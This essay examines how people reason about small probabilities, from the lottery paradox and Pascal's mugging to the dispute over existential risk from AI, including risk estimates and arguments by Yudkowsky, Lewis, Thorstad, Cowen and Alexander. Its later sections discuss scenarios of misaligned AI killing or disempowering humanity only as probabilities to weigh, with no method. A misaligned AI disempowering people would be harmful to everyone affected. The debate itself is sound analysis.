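Beliefs and choices about rare events can even err in opposite directions. *Self‐truncated sampling produces more moderate covariation judgment and related decision* (2023) cites studies in which people who had learned from experience overestimated how often rare events occur but still gave them too little weight when choosing.

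*Probabilistic Representation Differences between Decisions from Description and Decisions from Experience* (2024) uses vaccination as an everyday example. A parent who reads about a rare bad reaction on a website may give it too much weight, while a doctor who has vaccinated hundreds of children without seeing one may give it too little. *High impact low probability events* (2026), a review of research on such events, finds that people frequently neglect the risk of a disaster before one happens and often overestimate the risk of another afterwards.

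Yudkowsky's diagnosis that people make too much of small chances applies to chances that somebody has put into words, not to small chances in general. *Humans as intuitive classifiers* (2023) gives this some direct support, describing evidence that people give a rare outcome more weight merely because someone has presented it to them. The man had never thought about the odds that two genomes would match by accident until Yudkowsky told him, and nobody could learn odds like those from experience.

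### "Can I believe this?" and "Must I believe this?"

Thomas Gilovich, a psychologist at Cornell University, has a different explanation for why people keep weak beliefs. He suggested that people ask "Can I believe this?" about a claim they like and look for evidence that allows it, but ask "Must I believe this?" about a claim they dislike and look for a reason to reject it. Both searches tend to succeed, because almost any claim has some evidence for it and almost any body of evidence has a weakness.

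Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002), in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, tested this with a well-known puzzle. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. In a typical study, about 20% of people get it right, and many fail to pick the 7.

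In the first experiment, 44 Cornell undergraduates filled in a questionnaire that classed them as high or low in "emotional lability", meaning how strong and changeable their emotions were. They then tested a rule that everyone of one type in a certain group had died early. Of the students whose own type was supposed to die early, 46% chose the two cards needed to test the rule, compared with 10% of the others.

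In the second experiment, 80 students tested stereotypes. When the stereotype was an unflattering one about the student's own group, 52% solved the puzzle, compared with 16% of everyone else. Knowing the group well did not explain the difference, because students who tested a flattering stereotype about their own group did no better than the rest. Both samples were small and came from one university, but the gaps were large, and the second experiment repeated the first with different material.

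The students who disliked a rule reasoned better about it because they looked for a case that would refute it. The man in Yudkowsky's story disliked evolution, but he didn't look for a flaw in the DNA evidence. He only asked whether it left any chance that he was right. A person who takes "Can I believe this?" to mean "Is it possible?" can keep any belief without looking at the evidence, because the answer is always yes. They can reject any belief the same way by taking "Must I believe this?" to mean "Is it beyond all doubt?", since the answer to that is always no.

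Dawson and colleagues thought that few people go so far. In their other studies, people who disliked a claim usually accepted it after careful scrutiny if the evidence was solid. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay guessed that those who hold out are thinking about social permission rather than probability. The man reminded this reader of a lawyer saving the line "Mr Yudkowsky himself admitted there's a chance" for his closing argument.

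### The lottery paradox

Yudkowsky advises holding each claim with as much confidence as the evidence supports. But people also say flatly that they believe or know things. The lottery paradox, which the American philosopher Henry Kyburg set out in 1961, shows that a high probability isn't always enough to entitle them to say so.

In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing. If a person may believe any claim with a probability of at least 0.99, they may believe that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on for all 1,000 tickets. Together, these beliefs imply that every ticket will lose, but the person knows that one will win. A stricter threshold does not help, because a bigger lottery recreates the problem.

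Kyburg avoided the contradiction by denying that a person who may believe each of several claims may always believe all of them together. This is reasonable because the probability that k particular tickets all lose is 1 − k/1000. At a threshold of 0.99, one may believe that ten given tickets will all lose, but not eleven, and the probability that all thousand lose is zero. Someone who states only probabilities also avoids the contradiction, but gives up a convenient way of talking.

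Knowledge is harder to deal with than belief. Many people are unwilling to say they know a lottery ticket will lose, and longer odds don't seem to help, even at Powerball's one in 292.2 million. Yet after reading the winning numbers in a newspaper, they will say they know they lost, although newspapers surely misprint numbers more often than one time in 292.2 million. Knowing something must therefore take more than a high probability. The man could argue that if no odds are long enough for knowledge, Yudkowsky's figure, however large, did not entitle him to say he knew the match was no coincidence.

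One common explanation of the difference is that a ticket holder would have the same evidence even if the ticket were going to win, whereas the newspaper would almost certainly have printed other numbers if others had been drawn. On this account, the case for common ancestry is more like the newspaper because, leaving design aside, geneticists would almost certainly not have found a 98% match if humans and chimpanzees were unrelated. The narrower claim that the match is not a coincidence is more like the ticket, because geneticists would have seen the same 98% if it were one. Philosophers disagree about whether a person can know that humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor without knowing that the match is not a coincidence.

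Suppose the man is right that nobody may claim to know the match is not an accident. He still has no reason to believe that it is one. Even if a 0.999 probability of losing is too low for a ticket holder to know that his ticket will lose, a 0.001 probability of winning is much too low for him to believe that it will win. If all thousand ticket holders believed they were going to win, 999 of them would be wrong. The lottery guarantees that one of them would be right, but the man who doubted evolution had no such guarantee.

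## Deciding whether to act on a small chance: the dispute over AI risk

A person who thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of their house burning down this year should not believe that it will. They may still have good reason to buy a smoke alarm, because the case for a precaution depends on how bad the harm would be as well as how likely it is. If a fire would cost $400,000, the expected loss (the probability of the harm multiplied by its size) is $400 a year, and an alarm that halves it is worth up to $200 a year. A broken alarm is worth nothing, however likely a fire is, because it does not change the expected loss.

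One reader of Yudkowsky's 2008 essay added that actions, unlike beliefs, do not come in fractions. Someone who is 0.0001% sure that the Moon is made of green cheese still has to choose between building a whole spaceship to go there and staying at home.

In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* (2013), Yudkowsky discussed a famous case of the difference between believing and acting. The physicist Leo Szilard feared that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible, but Enrico Fermi dismissed this as a remote possibility. When their colleague Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by "remote", Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that a ten per cent chance of dying is not remote, and that he would worry if he had pneumonia and a doctor gave him those odds.

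Yudkowsky agreed with Rabi about the danger but thought Fermi's real mistake was his probability estimate, since nothing in the physics of the day made a chain reaction improbable. He suspected that if Fermi had foreseen Rabi's reply, Fermi would have said one per cent or one in 10,000 instead. Multiplying probability by harm does not help much if people choose the probability to get the answer they want.

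### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

The rule also gives strange results when the stakes are vast. The seventeenth-century French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that if God exists, believers gain an infinite reward. Any probability above zero, multiplied by infinity, is infinite, so belief seems worth any finite sacrifice. A standard objection is that one can also imagine a god who punishes belief, and the same multiplication then gives a reason not to believe.

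Pascal's mugging, which Yudkowsky devised in 2007, involves only finite stakes. A stranger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless you give him five dollars. Suppose he says 10^40 people and you put the chance that he is truthful at one in 10^30. The expected loss from refusing is then ten billion lives, so under the rule you should pay. Some philosophers accept this conclusion. Others would ignore probabilities below some threshold, but they disagree about where to set it.

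### The charge against people who worry about AI

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Critics sometimes say that people who work on existential risk from AI are like someone who pays Pascal's mugger: they know that disaster is very unlikely but insist that there is still a chance. Most of the arguments about AI concern the same inference as Yudkowsky's 2008 essay but don't mention it, though one LessWrong commenter used "There's still a chance, right?" as the name of a bias, the opposite of rounding 1% down to zero.

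Yudkowsky (2009), in *The Pascal's wager fallacy fallacy*, answered a similar charge about cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them. Whenever someone said that cryonics might give people a thousand more years of life, someone else would ask whether that was a form of Pascal's wager. Yudkowsky replied that the wager fails because its probability is tiny and because equally improbable gods would reward the opposite choice, not because the reward is large. A reader answered that the question is fair when an advocate describes a huge payoff but gives no probability.

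Yudkowsky later defended MIRI, his publisher, which also works on making advanced AI safe. A critic on LessWrong said that a talk supporting MIRI relied on a 1 in 2,000 chance of saving seven billion lives. Before watching the video of the talk, Yudkowsky promised to disown its argument if it relied on odds no better than that. He did not take up long-term projects on such low probabilities, he wrote, "though I sometimes avoid doing things for dangers that small".

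He found no such figure on the slides. The speaker had multiplied four probabilities:

- 80% that people eventually build AI
- 80% that AI without safeguards kills us
- 40% that we manage to make safeguards
- 30% that current work is the reason we manage it

The product is 0.0768, or about 7.7%. Yudkowsky thought some of the inputs were too low, but said that a chance of about 7% at a large payoff is a normal reason to act, and is why people start internet companies.

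The critic then objected to the 30%. He thought it absurdly high for the probability a donor needs, which is that humanity would survive with this organisation's work and die without it. The other three numbers multiply to about 26%, so if the 30% were instead 0.2%, the product would be about 1 in 2,000 after all. Whether the argument resembles Pascal's therefore depends mostly on this probability, the hardest of the four to estimate.

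Yudkowsky's distinction between projects and dangers does not follow from the rule of expected loss, which counts a life saved and a death avoided the same. It makes more sense as practical advice. Avoiding a danger may take a few minutes, while a project can take decades and crowd out better ones. He expected people to come across dozens of 0.01% chances of something big, and thought that panicking over each would leave no time for the larger chances.

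Gregory Lewis, who works on existential risk, argued in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* (2022) that much smaller chances can justify a precaution. Jet engines fail about once in 400,000 flight hours, and engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Pilots still rehearse for engine failure, and nobody calls this Pascal's mugging. Astronomers track asteroids even though the chance of a "planet killer" hitting the Earth is about one in a million to one in ten million per century.

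Lewis also showed that a fixed threshold is awkward because a risk that seems negligible once can become substantial when repeated. He estimated that crossing a road once without looking carries about an 8 in a million risk of serious injury. Someone who did this every day for seventy years would have nearly a one in five chance of being seriously injured.

Engineers can estimate the risk of a plane crash from millions of flights, but nobody has comparable data on AI. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell suggested in reply to Lewis that we should be wary of a tiny probability only when it lacks good evidence, since the estimate may then be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Lewis preferred to lower a speculative estimate, perhaps a great deal, and then use it like any other. This seems better than banning speculative estimates, though people can still disagree about how much to lower them.

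### How large the estimates are

Worrying about AI is a Pascal's wager only if the people who worry think the risk is tiny, and they do not. In *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, the blogger Ozy Brennan describes asking people in AI safety how likely humanity is to go extinct in the next decade. They gave figures such as 10%, 20% and 50%, and occasionally 99%. Brennan's own guess was about 1%, roughly the share of Americans in prison or jail. Brennan also acknowledged that people who expect extinction are the ones who take jobs trying to prevent it, so their answers are weak evidence of what experts in general think.

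Other estimates are lower, but most are still far above the tiny probabilities in Pascal-style arguments. A LessWrong reviewer wrote in 2025 that the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate was about 10%, the researcher Carl Shulman's was 20% and the forecaster Eli Lifland's was one in three. The reviewer's own estimate was 2.6% for misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone, plus perhaps 8% for extinction or permanent disempowerment through other uses of AI. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do as much good as possible, guessed that the chance of human extinction from any cause in the next ten years was about one in ten million. These numbers cover different periods, and some count disempowerment as well as death, so one can't average them.

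Price (2023) argued in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before we may ignore it. He was answering a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for a 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. For AI, Price suggested the standard of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk.

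He conceded that his principle could forbid almost anything if someone warned of a big enough disaster. He answered that we have to rely on the expertise of the people giving the warning, and that the probabilities they claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. The principle shows that a low probability does not justify refusing to examine a risk, but it does not determine how much to spend on it.

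*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, another post on the forum, proposes a threshold of a 1% chance that within a decade we will develop technology that we can't be confident of surviving. This is a weaker condition than a 1% chance of extinction. One online commenter went much further and made the mistake that critics complain about, writing that if there is even a 1% chance of AI destroying the human race, we must treat it as a certainty. Another answered that if AI risk were only 1%, people should work on whichever existential risks were larger.

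The philosopher David Thorstad found a subtler version among longtermists, who give great weight to the far future. In *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), he criticised what he called the nontrivial probability gambit, in which a longtermist who is asked for evidence of a bold claim about the future replies that it surely has at least a 1% chance of being true, and that this is enough when the stakes are so high. His main example was the claim that existential risk is high today but will soon fall by four or five orders of magnitude and stay low for perhaps a million years.

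Thorstad replied that most specific claims about the far future must have tiny probabilities, because so many of them exclude one another. He invented a "time of carols", in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever, and said he would readily give it a probability below one in 10^100. The gambit also gets weaker each time an argument relies on it. If an argument needs twelve independent claims and each has a 1% chance, the probability that all are true is one in 10^24.

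Yetter-Chappell, whom Thorstad had quoted, protested that he had used 1% only to illustrate that an unlikely hypothesis can still have high expected stakes. His arithmetic is right, but someone still has to defend the number, as Thorstad argues. Precautions against AI can be worthwhile even without counting future generations, since a 1% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 80 million lives. Thorstad doubts that the near-term risk is so high, which is a disagreement about evidence.

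### What one person can change

A high risk of extinction is not by itself a reason to work on reducing it. In *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, Thornley (2026) imagines that God will toss a coin at the end of time to send everyone to heaven or hell. A stranger offers to rig the toss so that everyone goes to heaven, in exchange for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but paying him would still be foolish because he almost certainly can't affect the coin. Likewise, a donation or a career has to lower the probability of disaster to be worthwhile.

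Yudkowsky had answered a form of this objection in a note added to *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*. In a large effort that either succeeds or fails, each extra dollar can raise the chance of success only very slightly. He thought this was unavoidable, and that it differs from Pascal's wager as long as the whole effort has a serious chance of succeeding. To choose between two such efforts, one compares how much the next dollar would raise each effort's chance of success.

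*Epistemics (Part 10)* quotes the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who suggested that a billion dollars of well-targeted spending would have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing an existential catastrophe from AI. If that catastrophe would kill eight billion people, a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing it would save 80,000 lives on average, at $12,500 each. A $1,000 donation would have only a 1 in 100 billion chance of preventing the catastrophe, if its effect were proportional, but the cost per life would be the same. The 1 in 100,000 figure is a guess, but a donor can use it to compare $12,500 with the cost of saving a life in other ways.

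This answers the objection that a single contribution is too small to matter, but it does not help if the whole effort is as useless as the stranger with the coin, or if it makes things worse. A commenter on Thornley's post noted that many people in AI safety think some of the field's respected projects raise the risk, though they disagree about which ones. A donor should subtract the chance of doing harm from the chance of doing good, and the result could be negative. Thornley still thought most people's chance of helping was high enough, because they are only a few acquaintances away from a president or the head of an AI company.

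### Uncertainty as a reason not to worry

In a 2023 post on his blog Marginal Revolution, Tyler Cowen used uncertainty to argue against worrying about AI. He wrote that nobody foresaw the effects of printing or fossil fuels at the start, and that nobody can foresee those of AI. He argued that people who debate the subject long enough become pessimistic, because destruction is easier to imagine than a future in which everything still works. Cowen called existential risk from AI "a distant possibility, just like every other future" and concluded that we should go ahead with the technology.

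In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), Scott Alexander summed up this argument as: the situation is completely uncertain, so it will be fine. He asked readers to imagine astronomers seeing a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would know what was going to happen, but few people would find that reassuring.

Alexander tried to find a stronger argument on Cowen's behalf, and considered three. One is that new inventions have a good record, since a hundred major ones have not killed humanity. But one could equally say that each more intelligent species in the human line wiped out the one before it. Another is that extinction is just one of a hundred possible futures, and so has a 1% chance. By that reasoning, the alien starship would become less dangerous whenever we imagined another thing the aliens might want. The third is that a danger without proof has a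 probability of zero, which Alexander compared to doctors' early assurances that there was no evidence of the new coronavirus spreading between people.

Cowen's remark that all futures are distant treats them as equally distant, much as the Fallacy of Gray treats all shades of gray as the same. Alexander complained that "distant possibility" could mean 33%, which was his own estimate of the risk of extinction, or 1%, or no particular number. He also advised giving a statement a 50% probability when one knows nothing about it. Like the hundred futures, this rule gives an answer that changes with how one divides the possibilities. Alexander didn't need it to ask Cowen for a specific case.

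The best defence of Cowen is probably that if nobody can foresee the effects of AI, nobody can foresee the effects of slowing it down either, and a policy that delays great benefits may not reduce the risk at all. Cowen was also right to distrust a long chain of new arguments. A LessWrong commenter observed that radical uncertainty should make extreme pessimists more optimistic, which is a fair point against people who are nearly sure of doom, but added that it should make optimists more pessimistic too. Going ahead with AI is also a policy whose effects nobody can foresee.

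### Hoping for a slim chance of survival

Someone who expects AI to kill everyone can still say "there's still a chance, right?", as the man who doubted evolution did. A LessWrong commenter once argued for persisting because the chance of success is small if you continue and zero if you give up. Yudkowsky replied that people had told him the same about lottery tickets. He said that, in his experience, this argument was usually an excuse for not facing a plan's flaws, and a strategy with a tiny chance of success simply fails.

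In April 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that humanity would not solve the problem of controlling advanced AI and that humanity's chance of survival was close to zero. He suggested that people aim to help humanity "die with dignity", and measured dignity by how much they raised the log odds of survival. A project that doubles the odds earns one bit of dignity, even if the odds remain very small.

On this scale, going from odds of one in a million to two in a million counts as much as going from even odds to two to one. The probability rises by about one in a million in the first case and 17 percentage points in the second, so an expected-value calculation would strongly favor the second. Log odds have the advantage that separate contributions add up. Twenty projects that each double the odds would raise them from one in a million to about even. Yudkowsky acknowledged that enough bits would mean survival,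 but told readers not to count on it.

This seems to conflict with what he said about lotteries, but he rejected acting as though a clever scheme will work just because everyone is doomed otherwise. People who reason that way make one comfortable assumption after another, and three assumptions with a 10% chance each leave them planning for a world with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real. He wanted them to plan for the world they expect, so that they would be ready if something unexpectedly went well.

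His advice on what to believe is therefore consistent, but his advice on what to do is harder to reconcile with his earlier refusal to take up long projects at odds of 1 in 2,000. When he wrote about that refusal, he assumed anyone could find or start a project with a better chance of saving the world. By 2022 he no longer thought so. Dignity was a goal people could reach even if humanity died. He also said he had worked hardest when survival seemed to be around 50% likely and was now trying a little less hard, as one would expect if he still cared about the size of the chance.

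Most of his critics are not clinging to a sliver of hope. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI would almost certainly kill everyone. The LessWrong reviewer who put the risk from misaligned AI at 2.6% was reviewing this book, and listed five things that all have to go wrong:

- We build superintelligent AI (90%).
- Ordinary training does not make it safe (30%).
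- Further research does not make it safe either (30%).
- No alarming incident leads to a ban in time (about even odds).
- The AI is able to kill everyone (80%).

These multiply to about 3%, close to the reviewer's figure. A commenter objected that mistakes in the estimates would tend to go together. Multiplying the estimates is legitimate because each assumes that the other safeguards have failed, but correlated mistakes can still make the result too low. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that all five steps are certain to go wrong and that each has an 80% chance of going wrong. Multiplying the average chance for each step, 90%, gives 59%, but the chance of all five going wrong is about 66%. In *Being Half-Rational*, Yudkowsky had also warned that people can make almost anything look improbable by listing the steps it needs and leaving out the other ways it could happen.

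The reviewer accused Yudkowsky and Soares of telling stories in which AI kills everyone and then treating the outcome as certain, when a story shows only that something is possible. But the reviewer also thought a 2.6% risk was outrageous, compared it to riding in a car driven by a ten-year-old, and encouraged readers to look for jobs in AI safety.
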